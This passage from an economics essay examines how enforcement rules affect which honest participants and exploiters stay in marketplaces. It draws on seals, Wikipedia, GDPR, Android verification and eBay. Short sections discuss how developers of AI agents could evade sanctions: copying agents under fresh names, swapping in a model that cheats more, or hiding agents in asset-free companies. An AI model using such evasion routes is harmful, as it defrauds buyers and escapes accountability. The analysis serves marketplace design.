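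In the participation model, when names are free, an exploiter who is caught loses only what it takes to start again. Dues increase that loss but also add to an honest newcomer's compliance cost. An honest agent pays them once, while an exploiter pays on arrival and again after each ban. If the operator catches 30% of exploiters a year, an exploiter pays on average only 1.3 times as much as an honest agent in the first year. In the earlier example of 80 honest agents and 20 exploiters, each exploiter's burden had to be twice an honest agent's to keep the exploiters' share from rising. Ignoring false positives, dues alone would achieve this only if the operator caught each exploiter about once a year.

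An entry fee wastes less than mistreating newcomers, but the same sum means more to some people than to others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, money matters 100 times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones. To deter a wealthy player, the fee has to outweigh the one point gained by cheating once. The same fee is worth 100 points to a poor player, who would earn only ten by cooperating for an average stay of ten rounds. Friedman and Resnick conclude that the best fee will often keep out some players and still fail to deter the wealthiest. They prefer a certificate that gives each person a single lasting pseudonym.

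### Agents that developers can copy and rename

An exploiter can run hundreds of copies of a software agent at once under different names, whereas a person who changes names is still one person. If the dues are a waiting period or a series of small jobs, all the copies can complete them at the same time. The exploiter can then hold the established names in reserve and switch to a new one after each ban. An honest developer with one agent has to complete the same dues before earning full pay. Copies can also inflate their records by hiring and praising one another, but Friedman and Resnick's model assumes that the public record is accurate.

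A developer could also build a good record with a careful model and then, under the same name, substitute a cheaper one that cheats more. Gray Swan found large differences between models in its tests, so the substitution could matter a great deal to buyers.

Many agents are also short-lived. Even with permanent names, Friedman and Resnick's basic result assumes that members stay for at least two rounds on average. An agent launched for one task and then deleted has no future earnings to protect, so the penalty has to reach its owner.

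Copying does help an operator that can recognise the model or code behind several names, because evidence against one copy then also counts against the others. The exploiter has to change the agent as well as its name, which makes evasion harder.

### Sellers with little to lose

A penalty won't deter someone who can't pay it, even if their name is permanent and the verdict is accurate. Shavell (1986) observes in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Such people take too many risks and too little care. A utility worth $100 million, for example, might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because it can't lose more than it has.

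Suppose an accident would cause $100,000 of damage, and precautions costing $2,000 would reduce its probability from 10% to 5%. The precautions are worthwhile because they prevent $5,000 of damage on average. But for someone who can pay at most $30,000, the precautions reduce the expected payment by only $1,500, so that person won't take them.

This assumes strict liability, under which people pay for any harm they cause. In this example, only those with more than $40,000 would take the precautions. Under a negligence rule, someone who takes proper care pays nothing even if an accident happens. Taking the precautions therefore removes the whole 10% risk of having to pay, so anyone with more than $20,000 will take them. A marketplace could similarly encourage poorer sellers to take specified precautions by exempting those who do from penalties, provided it can judge correctly who took them.

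People with few assets also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of coverage, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance works well if insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, full coverage can make matters worse, because customers no longer risk even their own assets.

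A rule that admits only people with enough assets to pay for the worst accident can create a different problem by excluding people who ought to take part. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but on average causes only $100,000. A requirement to hold $2 million would exclude owners who would gladly pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005) repeats this warning about people with low assets in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*.

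In the participation model, participants with few assets can lose only what they have, whether they are caught doing harm or flagged by mistake. Suppose the fine is 300, as in the earlier example, and honest sellers can pay it but exploiters can lose only 50. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a detection rate of 30%, the fine costs an honest seller 30 on average and an exploiter only 15.

Exploiters can also arrange to have little to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. The eventual damages can be very large, so a firm has a strong reason to avoid paying them, and the delay gives it time to move the dangerous work into a separate company that has few assets for victims to claim.

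Ringleb and Wiggins link changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how often small corporations entered risky industries. They suggest that firms' efforts to shed dangerous work may be a significant problem. The timing is consistent with this, but the evidence is indirect, because a count of new companies doesn't show why they entered. They could also have entered because they had specialist skills or lower costs. A stronger test would trace particular tasks from large firms to small ones, and compare dangers that appear quickly with those that take decades.

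Agent developers could use the same method at much lower cost by placing each agent in a separate company and withdrawing its earnings every day. If a skill copied passwords in March and the thefts began in June, the company might have nothing left for victims to recover.

### Larger penalties and more detection

An operator might respond by raising penalties or catching more exploiters. In Gary Becker's 1968 economic theory of crime, both reduce the expected gain from cheating, but in a marketplace they can also make honest participation less rewarding.

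The table again uses the marketplace with 80 honest agents and 20 exploiters. In the original check, 10% of honest agents lost 100 each and 30% of exploiters lost 50 each.

| | Honest burden | Exploiter burden | Honest agents who stay | Exploiters who stay | Exploiter share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original check | 40 | 25 | 48 | 17.5 | 26.7% |
| Penalty rises by 100 and everyone can pay | 50 | 55 | 40 | 14.5 | 26.6% |
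| Penalty rises by 100 but exploiters can't pay more | 50 | 25 | 40 | 17.5 | 30.4% |
| A better detector catches 60% of exploiters | 40 | 40 | 48 | 16 | 25.0% |
| Looser flagging catches 60%, but false positives rise to 25% | 55 | 40 | 36 | 16 | 30.8% |
| Better detector and higher penalty, and everyone can pay | 50 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 20.0% |

Raising the penalty by 100 adds 10 to the honest agents' burden and 30 to the exploiters'. This ratio of 3 is just above the 2.9 needed to keep the exploiters' share from rising. The higher penalty drives out eight honest agents and three exploiters, which barely changes that share. If exploiters have nothing more to lose, or return under new names, only the honest agents leave. A larger penalty works best when false positives are rare, names are hard to replace and exploiters can pay.

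Larger penalties don't always deter people in the laboratory either. Rizzolli and Stanca describe an experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch and Christina Strassmair in which people stole less when the chance of detection was small than when the expected penalty was higher. Penalties deterred theft as the theory predicts only when they became even more severe. Schildberg-Hörisch and Strassmair concluded that the threat of punishment may weaken people's own willingness to obey the law.

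The effect of a higher detection rate depends on how the operator achieves it. Rizzolli and Stanca note that a higher standard of proof spares more innocent people but lets more guilty ones escape, while better forensic technology reduces both errors. An operator that flags more agents on weaker evidence faces the same trade-off. In the table, both methods double the detection rate, but looser flagging drives out 12 more honest agents and raises the exploiter share, while the better detector lowers that share.

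If the operator catches an exploiter before paying out its earnings, the exploiter loses some of its gain, even if it has no assets and takes a new name every week. The operator might therefore hold every seller's earnings for a month while it checks their work. But an honest developer who needs the money for rent may not be able to wait, while a well-funded exploiter would hardly notice the delay.

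## What do studies of online platforms show about who stays and who leaves?

A researcher who wants to find out whether a rule raised the share of exploiters needs to know what fraction of honest participants left and what fraction of exploiters stayed. The second number is hard to get because exploiters hide that they are exploiters. Three studies of online platforms and a rule that Google is now introducing on Android phones each provide part of the answer, but none provides both numbers.

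| Case | Honest exit | Exploiter survival |
|---|---|---|
| Trust seals on websites | Not measured | Not measured, although the exploiter share among seal holders is |
| Newcomers to Wikipedia | Measured | Not measured |
| Apps after the EU's privacy law | Departures measured, but not honesty | Not measured |
| Identity checks for Android developers | Too early | Too early |

### Trust seals and the websites that bought them

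In the early 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from an organisation that vouched for how they treated visitors' data. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which charged up to $7,999 a year. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one.

He started from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that a site is trustworthy once a visitor has seen the seal:

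*P(trustworthy | seal) = P(seal | trustworthy) × P(trustworthy) ÷ P(seal)*

The vertical bar means "given". The seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than sites in general or, equivalently, than untrustworthy sites. Edelman proves that this is equivalent to a simpler test, which is whether sites with the seal are trustworthy more often than sites without it.

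Edelman used ratings data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address into each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed each program a site offered, using a separate virtual computer for each one, and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched these ratings to the seal organisations' member lists for about half a million of the most visited sites.

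| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Untrustworthy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones, so the seal should have made visitors slightly more suspicious of a site.

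The gap remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and whether its address ended in .com or .org. Complex sites might be both more likely to buy a seal and more likely to fail an automated test, so he also looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The estimated effect was about half as large among these sites but still statistically significant.

SiteAdvisor's ratings are easier to dispute. Edelman disclosed that he sat on its advisory board. TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of the study that SiteAdvisor was a useful monitoring tool but no authority on privacy, and that it sometimes erred towards rating sites as untrustworthy. TRUSTe's rules set no limit on how many emails a site could send or what its software did, so a site could obey every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good practice.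 One site that TRUSTe certified, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and giving it one email address led to 485 messages a week.

TRUSTe also said that 12% of applicants failed to earn its seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both statements could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a reviewer can reject 12% of applicants and still certify a group that is worse than average if bad sites are more likely to apply.

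Of four abusive members that Edelman had named, TRUSTe said that two had left the programme, a third, FunWebProducts, had appeared on its list only because of a database error, and the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification programme. Edelman's count of 50 may therefore include some sites that never held the seal. But Carolyn Hodge, commenting for TRUSTe below its reply, wrote that some companies were no longer members because Edelman had pointed them out. TRUSTe's own enforcement appears to have been light. Edelman reports that it had revoked two certificates in ten years and had concluded that none of 3,416 complaints since January 2003 required a member to change anything. TRUSTe also earned a fee only for sites it approved.

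### How a lax seal got worse

Edelman used archived member lists to trace TRUSTe's history. In January 1998 none of its 28 members was untrustworthy. By January 2006 it had 1,554 members, of whom 3.41% were. (This is lower than 5.4% because it covers every member, including those outside the group of most visited sites.)

He had no record of how sites had behaved in earlier years, so he applied their current ratings to the past. A member that turned abusive in 2004 therefore counts as untrustworthy in 1999, and one that reformed counts as trustworthy throughout. Assuming that sites don't change, the rise shows a change in who belonged. The starting point of zero is weak evidence, because a random group of 28 sites would probably have included at most one or two bad ones. By January 1999, with 319 members, the figure was already 2.19%. The increase from there to 3.41% is based on more sites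 but is much smaller.

TRUSTe's seal survived for years, although an uninformative seal should disappear once buyers learn to ignore it. Edelman suggests that its founding members were trustworthy companies that gave it a good reputation, and that visitors were slow to notice when the membership changed. Until they did, bad sites could profit from that reputation.

This is adverse selection, but not exit caused by enforcement, because TRUSTe's checks were too weak to drive anyone away and a site without the seal could operate as before. Edelman's study is evidence that a lax badge can attract exploiters, but it provides no evidence that strict rules drive out honest firms.

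The stricter seal in the study, BBBOnLine, bears a little more on that question. It belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of self-regulatory business groups. It charged nearly as much as TRUSTe, up to $7,000 a year, but it examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Only three of its 287 members in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected in a random group of that size. The difference could be luck, since none of Edelman's estimates for BBBOnLine is statistically significant, but the raw figures point in the opposite direction from TRUSTe's.

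BBBOnLine's privacy programme had issued only 631 certificates, and applicants faced a backlog and slow approval. It later closed to new applicants, apparently because so few sites had chosen to join. The Better Business Bureau's other seal, for reliability, had about 50,000 members. The Bureau examined these sites less closely, and Edelman found them somewhat less trustworthy than the privacy programme's members. The privacy programme's stricter review may have put off many good sites as well as bad ones, but Edelman could not count the good sites that considered applying and decided against it.

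### Well-meaning newcomers to Wikipedia

The evidence that honest participants leave is better for Wikipedia, where they were volunteers. The number of active editors on the English-language edition peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, linked the decline to how Wikipedia had learned to deal with vandalism. From 2006 volunteers built software that could undo bad edits quickly. One program, ClueBot NG, came to reject more than 40,000 acts of vandalism a month, typically within five seconds. Others, such as Huggle, show a human editor a queue of suspicious edits to approve or undo with one click.

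Halfaker and colleagues randomly sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Raters who couldn't see the dates read each newcomer's first session of edits and sorted the newcomers into four groups: vandals, people doing damage for fun, people trying but failing to help, and people making valuable contributions. The researchers counted the last two groups as desirable. When five raters judged the same 100 people, 93.6% of their ratings matched the group's judgment of who was desirable. Newcomers "survived" if they edited again two to six months after their first session.

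| Desirable newcomers | First half of 2006 | First half of 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had an edit undone in their first session | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Survived | 25.6% | 11.7% |

Newcomers had not become worse over that period. About 80% of them were desirable in early 2006, and the proportion stayed roughly steady afterwards.

Among 1,708 desirable newcomers, those who had an edit undone in their first session had about 40% lower odds of continuing to edit. The odds were even lower if the person who undid the edit had used one of the tools, but this estimate is so imprecise that the extra effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost total. A tool might matter partly because its users seldom explained themselves. When a newcomer went to an article's discussion page after losing an edit, editors who had undone it by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010, while Huggle users replied 7% of the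 time.

But undone edits can't account for most of the fall in survival. The share of desirable newcomers who had an edit undone rose by about 12 percentage points. If all these extra people left, and a quarter of them would otherwise have stayed, survival would have dropped by about three points, but it dropped by 14. The tools don't fit the timing well either. Survival had already halved by early 2007, but the tools accounted for none of the undone edits by desirable newcomers in 2006 and reached 40% only in 2010. Halfaker and colleagues argue that the community's stricter reaction to newcomers caused the decline "at least in part". They also found that people were deleting newcomers' articles and that the rules had become harder to change. Other researchers have suggested that there was less left to write.

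In the participation model, volunteers are close to leaving from the start. They earn no money, so a small burden can outweigh what they gain. A developer who makes a living from a marketplace would put up with more.

The study doesn't report how many vandals survived, so it can't show whether their share of the remaining editors rose. The mix of people arriving was steady, and desirable newcomers' survival fell by 54%, so the vandals' share would have risen only if their survival fell by less than that. Software built to catch vandals may well have cut their survival by more. But a vandal who abandons one account can open another, which the data would show as one departure and one new arrival.

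The tools did reduce damage. Halfaker and colleagues cite earlier work showing that vandalism stayed visible for less and less time, and they expect that quality would suffer without the software. Wikipedia may therefore have lost good volunteers while becoming better protected against vandalism.

### Which apps left after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It required app developers to protect personal data, get consent to use it, and let people correct or erase it, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of annual revenue, whichever was larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the law took effect. The store had 2.8 million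 apps available in late 2017, and that number fell by almost a third within about a year.

The apps that left were worse by several measures. Among apps available just before the law, 29.7% of those that asked for access to sensitive information, such as contacts or location, left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. If half of all apps had asked for such access beforehand, their share of the remaining apps would have fallen to about 45%. The departing apps had also received fewer updates. Although they made up a third of the market, they accounted for only 3.3% of its usage on average.

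An honest app may need sensitive information. A navigation app needs to know where its user is, and a careful developer of such an app may have paid more to comply than the developer of a calculator. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers who were still in business in 2019, and one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One had withdrawn several small apps to reduce the risk because the legal position was unclear. These developers were not necessarily breaking the law, and a developer who ignored it could leave an app in the store and hope that nobody investigated. The study did not measure how many did so.

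The larger loss was in new apps, whose number fell by 47.2% after the law took effect. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40.0%, which suggests that developers could not reliably predict which apps would succeed. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run the drop in new apps would cut the value consumers get from apps by about a third, not counting any gains in privacy. New apps did become somewhat less intrusive, with 44% asking for sensitive access compared with about 50% before, though part of that change continued an earlier trend.

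Few people used the apps that left, but many would have used some of the apps that developers never launched. An operator who counted only departures would therefore have judged the rule too favourably.

Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison, because the law covers any firm in the world that handles Europeans' data. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left, compared with between 37.7% and 50% in each of six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. These figures fit a law with worldwide reach, but they would also fit some other shock that hit every developer at once. Google, for example, had been removing apps for breaking its policies, more than 700,000 in 2017, although its main policy changes came well before or well after the spike in departures. New apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, so Google's policies are unlikely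 to explain the drop in entry.

### Identity checks for Android developers

Google announced in August 2025 that developers would have to register their identity before people could install their apps in the normal way on certified Android devices, which ship with Google's services. The rule also applies to apps from outside Google's store. The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries* (2026) cites an estimate that certified devices make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

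The rule is meant to make re-entry harder. In *Android developer verification*, Forsythe (2026), Google's director of product management for Android app safety, said it would stop malicious developers from hiding behind anonymity. Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer* adds that Google checks the developer's identity but does not review what the app does. A criminal who registers with someone else's documents can therefore still publish malware, but will need another identity after a ban.

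The campaign Keep Android Open objects that standard registration requires developers to pay a fee, accept Google's terms, hand over government identification and list every app. It mainly argues that malware authors can register, while independent developers and dissidents often can't. In effect, the campaign predicts that enforcement will drive out independent developers and dissidents, but it gives no figures for them or for malware authors. For a dissident, the main burden is the risk of being identified, which a lower fee would not remove.

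F-Droid, a non-profit catalogue of free and open-source apps, said in its 2025 statement that it cannot make its developers register with Google. It also said that it cannot register their apps itself, because that would effectively take away the developers' right to distribute them elsewhere. It predicted that the registration rule would end the project. According to Android Authority, F-Droid also argued that Google's own store has repeatedly hosted malicious apps, and that Android's built-in Play Protect tool can already remove them.

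Google has responded by reducing the burden on small developers. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that students and hobbyists can now share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing identification. Google says that registering an app takes less than ten minutes. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps through Google's "advanced flow". *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) notes that this includes a 24-hour wait. Google says the obstacles protect people when a scammer is pressuring them to install something. Keep Android Open counts nine steps and argues that almost nobody will complete them. If so, an honest developer who stays unregistered will still be allowed to distribute an app but will lose most of its potential users.

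The checks began on 30 September 2026 at participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google will start extending them to every country in January 2027, first to seven large distributors and then to all other sources over several months. Pogorelec reports that registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installs.

We can't tell much from that figure about who will leave, because it counts installs rather than developers. After the GDPR, a third of apps disappeared from the Play Store, but they accounted for only 3.3% of usage. Many small developers could similarly leave Android without changing Google's percentage much. The percentage also doesn't measure how many of the registered developers are exploiters. Researchers could investigate both questions by comparing malware and developer departures in the first four countries with those in similar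 countries where the checks start later.

F-Droid has not closed. In September, Mehta (2026) reported in *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* that F-Droid was about to release a completely rewritten version of its app. But the rule will not apply to open-source catalogues until Google extends it beyond the large stores in 2027, so F-Droid's prediction has not yet been tested.

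## When do stricter rules attract honest participants instead?

Honest sellers have good reason to want enforcement. In the earlier skills marketplace example, exploiters reduced what buyers would pay for a skill from $50 to $30. If a new check halves the exploiter share from 10% to 5%, buyers will pay $40, and a developer who makes 200 sales a year will earn an extra $2,000. If complying costs her $1,000, she still gains $1,000, and honest developers who stayed away at $30 may now join.

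There is some evidence that information about sellers supports prices in this way. Saeedi (2019), in *Reputation and adverse selection*, estimated from eBay data that removing the site's reputation system would lower prices and give low-quality sellers a larger share of the market.

But a developer who makes only 50 sales a year is worse off under the same check, because she gains $500 and pays $1,000. A rule can therefore clean up a market and still drive out its smallest honest sellers.

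### Minimum standards in a lemons market

In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), the economist Hayne Leland asked when a minimum quality standard, such as a medical licence, improves a market where buyers can't judge quality.

Akerlof's example, in which quality runs from 0 to 2 and no car sells, shows how a standard could help. Suppose a regulator bans cars with quality below 0.5. At a price *p*, owners of cars with quality between 0.5 and *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is (0.5 + *p*)/2. Buyers value a car at one and a half times its quality, so they will pay up to ¾ × (0.5 + *p*). That equals the price when *p* is 1.5, so every car between 0.5 and 1.5 now sells.

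| Minimum quality | Cars that sell | Share of the possible gains from trade |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% |
| 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.67 | 0.67 to 2 | 89% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 75% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 to 2 | 44% |

Banning the worst cars raises the average quality, so buyers pay more and owners of better cars become willing to sell. Once the standard reaches two thirds, every permitted car sells. Raising it further only prevents sales that would have benefited both buyer and seller. The calculation assumes inspections are free and always accurate.

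Leland's model lets the price depend on how many sellers remain as well as on how good they are. The blog Healthcare Economist gives the condition for a stable market when quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1:

*R(q\*) = p((q\* + L)/2, q\* − L)*

Here *L* is the standard and *q\** is the quality of the best seller who stays. *R(q\*)* is what that seller could earn elsewhere, and *p* is what buyers will pay, given the average quality and the number of sellers. A higher standard raises average quality but leaves fewer sellers.

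According to the blog, licensing helps most when buyers care a lot about quality, when a higher price doesn't put many of them off and when good quality costs little to provide, though medicine probably doesn't meet the last condition. The blog also notes that Leland thought certification would probably be better than licensing, even where licensing helps. Certification informs buyers but lets uncertified sellers keep working.

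The result also depends on which participants have the best alternatives. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Michael Metzger studied markets in which suppliers' opportunity costs fall as quality rises. Under that assumption, licensing is not always desirable. This parallels de Meza and Webb's work on lending, where the better participants stay in the market without intervention if the worse ones have the least to gain.

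Leland found that a profession or industry that sets its own standard is likely to set it too high. Suppose a standard admits 80 developers. Each does one job for $50 at a cost of $20, so their combined profit is $2,400. A stricter standard admits only 60. Their work is worth $5 more to each buyer, but scarcity raises the price to $65, so their combined profit is $2,700. Their customers each pay $15 more for $5 of extra quality, a combined loss of $600, and 20 other customers get no service. A marketplace that let its established developers write the entry test would give them the same incentive to make it too strict.

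Gehrig and Jost (1995) found in *Quacks, Lemons, and Self Regulation* that suppliers may want to set and enforce standards for their own industry when customers can judge a product only by using it. This incentive weakens as monitoring becomes more expensive and as the number of members grows, so it would probably be weak among thousands of anonymous developers.

### When eBay buyers could complain freely

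Until May 2008, eBay's buyers and sellers rated each other, and sellers could punish a complaint with a bad rating. *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) found that when a buyer rated first, sellers gave a negative or neutral rating in response to 37% of negative or neutral ratings, but only 0.04% of positive ones. eBay then allowed sellers to leave only positive ratings, and large sellers objected publicly.

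Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users from 2006 to 2009. They needed a measure of service that the change didn't directly affect, so they used the anonymous one-to-five-star ratings that eBay had introduced a year before the change. These ratings covered matters such as shipping speed and the accuracy of descriptions. Sellers saw only the averages, so they couldn't retaliate against individual buyers.

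After May 2008 the average anonymous rating rose from 4.71 to 4.76. Most sellers had scores so close together that this small rise was enough to move a seller from about the 40th percentile to the 60th. Sellers in the bottom half improved by 0.09 and those in the top half by 0.03.

Sellers did not leave noticeably faster. About 1.2% had been leaving each month, and the estimated change was 0.04 percentage points. The rate didn't change significantly among either the better or the worse sellers. Klein and colleagues conclude that satisfaction rose because sellers behaved better, which was less of a sacrifice than giving up their business on eBay. They also read 470 earlier complaints. Buyers mentioned poor communication in 43% of them and slow shipping in 11.5%, both fairly easy to fix. But in 38%, buyers said the item had never arrived, and some of those sellers may have been thieves.

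Hui and colleagues used eBay's internal records and instead attributed 49% to 77% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or selling less. They argue that Klein and colleagues' sample consisted of established sellers, who are less likely to leave, and that counting departures misses sellers who stay but lose most of their trade. When they applied their method to Klein and colleagues' data, they still attributed 48% to 58% of the improvement to bad sellers leaving or selling less.

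It is hard to separate the effect of fewer sales from the effect of fewer complaints per sale. Say a bad seller makes 100 sales and causes nine complaints before the rule, then makes 50 sales and causes three complaints after it. The 50 lost sales account for 4.5 of the six avoided complaints (75%) if we use the old complaint rate of 9%, but only three (50%) if we use the new rate of 6%.

The departure figures are also inconclusive. Klein and colleagues' estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise of about a third in the monthly departure rate. Hui and colleagues found increases of 1.6% and 16.5%, depending on how long a seller had to be inactive to count as having left. Neither study had a comparable market without the change as a control.

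Both explanations are good for honest sellers. The rule didn't require them to fill in a form or wait for approval, and there is no sign that the better-rated ones left. They did lose a defence against unfair ratings, which could be expensive. Cabral and Hortacsu found that when an eBay seller received a first negative rating, weekly sales growth dropped from 7% to minus 7%. The size of that drop also explains why bad sellers had to respond.

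### A badge that became harder to earn

In 2009 eBay replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a stricter "Top Rated Seller" badge. To earn it, a seller needed very few low ratings and disputes, and at least 100 sales totaling at least $3,000 over the previous year. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10% to roughly 4% immediately after the change.

Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) predicted in *Raising the Bar* that the stricter badge would attract both very good and very bad sellers. Suppose a market has equal numbers of poor, middling and excellent sellers, whose goods are worth $10, $20 and $30. Buyers see only whether a seller has a badge, so they pay the average value of the goods sold by all sellers with the same badge status.

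| Seller | Price when middling sellers have the badge | Price when only excellent sellers have it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | $10 | $15 |
| Middling | $25 | $15 |
| Excellent | $25 | $30 |

Excellent sellers gain because the badge no longer covers middling sellers. Poor sellers also gain, because lacking a badge is no longer a sign of the worst quality. Middling sellers lose $10 each unless they can improve enough to get the badge back.

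To test this, Hui and colleagues compared about 400 product categories. The rule was the same in all of them, but some lost under 10% of their badges and others lost as much as half. They measured quality as the percentage of all a seller's transactions that received a positive rating, so transactions with no rating lowered the seller's score.

For every extra 10% of badges that a category lost, it gained about 1.2% more entrants over the next three months. The difference faded after six months. The average entrant was also better, and remained so throughout the year. The top fifth of entrants improved by a statistically significant amount. The bottom tenth got worse, as predicted, but that change could have been due to chance. *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), the American Economic Association's summary of the published paper, reports more entry by both very low-quality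 and very good sellers.

Prices mostly moved as the model predicted. Over three months, sellers who kept the badge received about 5% more for the same products, and sellers who had never had one received nearly 3% more. Those who lost it received slightly less. Among existing sellers, those who lost the badge and earned it back within three months improved most clearly. Consumers gained an average of 2%, according to a rough estimate.

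This is the best evidence here that stricter rules can attract good sellers, but about 87% of the entrants already sold in another eBay category, so they may have just moved their business from one category to another. The new badge also came with a 20% discount on eBay's commission and a better position in search results, which may have attracted sellers as much as the higher standard did.

A low-quality seller on eBay isn't necessarily dishonest either, since packing parcels badly can also earn poor ratings. But an exploiter without a badge would benefit from the change just as any other low-quality seller would. Xiang Hui told the AEA that ride-hailing platforms might do better to lower the bar, because passengers need an acceptable driver more than an outstanding one.

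### Choosing to join a group that punishes

In an experiment published in *Science* in 2006, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose whether to be subject to enforcement. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) gives a full account.

In each of 30 rounds, 84 participants chose between two groups. Everyone then received 20 units of money and decided how much to put into their group's common fund, which benefited all members equally. A member did best by contributing nothing while the others contributed everything. If everybody contributed everything and nobody punished, each person finished with 52 units, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

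Members of one group only made contributions, while members of the other then saw what each person had contributed and could reward or punish one another. Each unit spent on punishment took three units from the target, and each unit spent on a reward gave the recipient one.

| | Group with punishment | Group without |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who chose it, first round | 37% | 63% |
| Average contribution, first round | 12.7 | 7.3 |
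| Average earnings, first round | 38.1 | 44.4 |
| Participants who chose it, last round | 93% | 7% |
| Average contribution, last round | 19.4 | 0 |

About 13% of all participants brought about this reversal. In the first round, they joined the punishing group, contributed at least 15 units and paid to punish those who contributed little, which made free-riding there expensive. From the fifth round onwards, generous members of the punishing group earned more than free-riders in the other group, so people moved to the punishing group.

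In about 80% of moves into the punishing group, the newcomer contributed more than before, and in 27% of moves the newcomer went from giving nothing to giving everything. Nearly two thirds of newcomers also started punishing others immediately, although they would have earned more by leaving that to someone else. As contributions rose, there was less to punish, and by the end punishers earned under 2% less than other generous members.

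*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2006) also reports that participants frequently formed institutions to punish free-riders. In a follow-up by Gürerk and colleagues, a group that could only punish did as well as one that could also reward, while a group that could only reward did poorly. In another follow-up, participants who learned how earlier games had ended were less reluctant to join the punishing group and lost less in the early rounds. Similarly, an operator could publish results from an earlier trial before asking honest sellers to accept a new rule. An operator that judged the rule by how many sellers left in the first month might abandon it too soon.

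The experiment left out most of what makes rules hard to enforce in a marketplace. Members saw exactly who had contributed what, so they never mistook a generous person for a free-rider and punished them. Nobody could escape punishment by taking a new name, and everyone had enough money for punishment to hurt. Researchers have since given language models the same choice.

### Firms that list shares under stricter rules

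The bonding hypothesis in finance is a similar argument. Investors in a country with weak courts may worry that a company's managers will divert its profits, and so pay less for its shares. The company can also list its shares in New York, which subjects it to American disclosure rules and the risk of American lawsuits.

Suppose a listing costs $5 million a year and raises the company's value to its owners by the equivalent of $12 million a year. An honest owner gains $7 million a year. An owner who secretly takes $20 million a year from other shareholders would have to stop to list, so that owner stays away. The stricter rule then attracts honest firms because obeying it costs dishonest ones more, producing a separating equilibrium.

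The evidence on prices is consistent with this. Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz (2004) found in *Why Are Foreign Firms Listed in the U.S. Worth More?* that, at the end of 1997, the ratio of market value to asset value was 16.5% higher for foreign companies with US listings than for others from the same countries, and 37% higher for those on the major exchanges. However, companies with better prospects may be both more valuable and more likely to list in New York. Klein and colleagues cite a study by Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen that partly avoids this problem by examining an extension of disclosure requirements. The firms most affected had unusually high share returns, which suggests that investors valued the rules.

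The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tested the limits of this argument. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress made executives of listed companies certify their accounts and report on their internal financial controls. Much of the cost of complying did not depend on a company's size.

Joseph Piotroski and Suraj Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, studied companies that listed in the United States or Britain between 1995 and 2006. Large foreign companies were as likely to choose an American exchange after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as before it. Small ones became less likely to choose Nasdaq over London's lightly regulated Alternative Investment Market.

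This could mean that the Act priced out small honest companies, or that it put off companies with something to hide. Piotroski and Srinivasan suggest that both happened to some extent. Small companies were less able to bear the cost, but losing those with weaker governance may also have made an American listing a better sign of quality.

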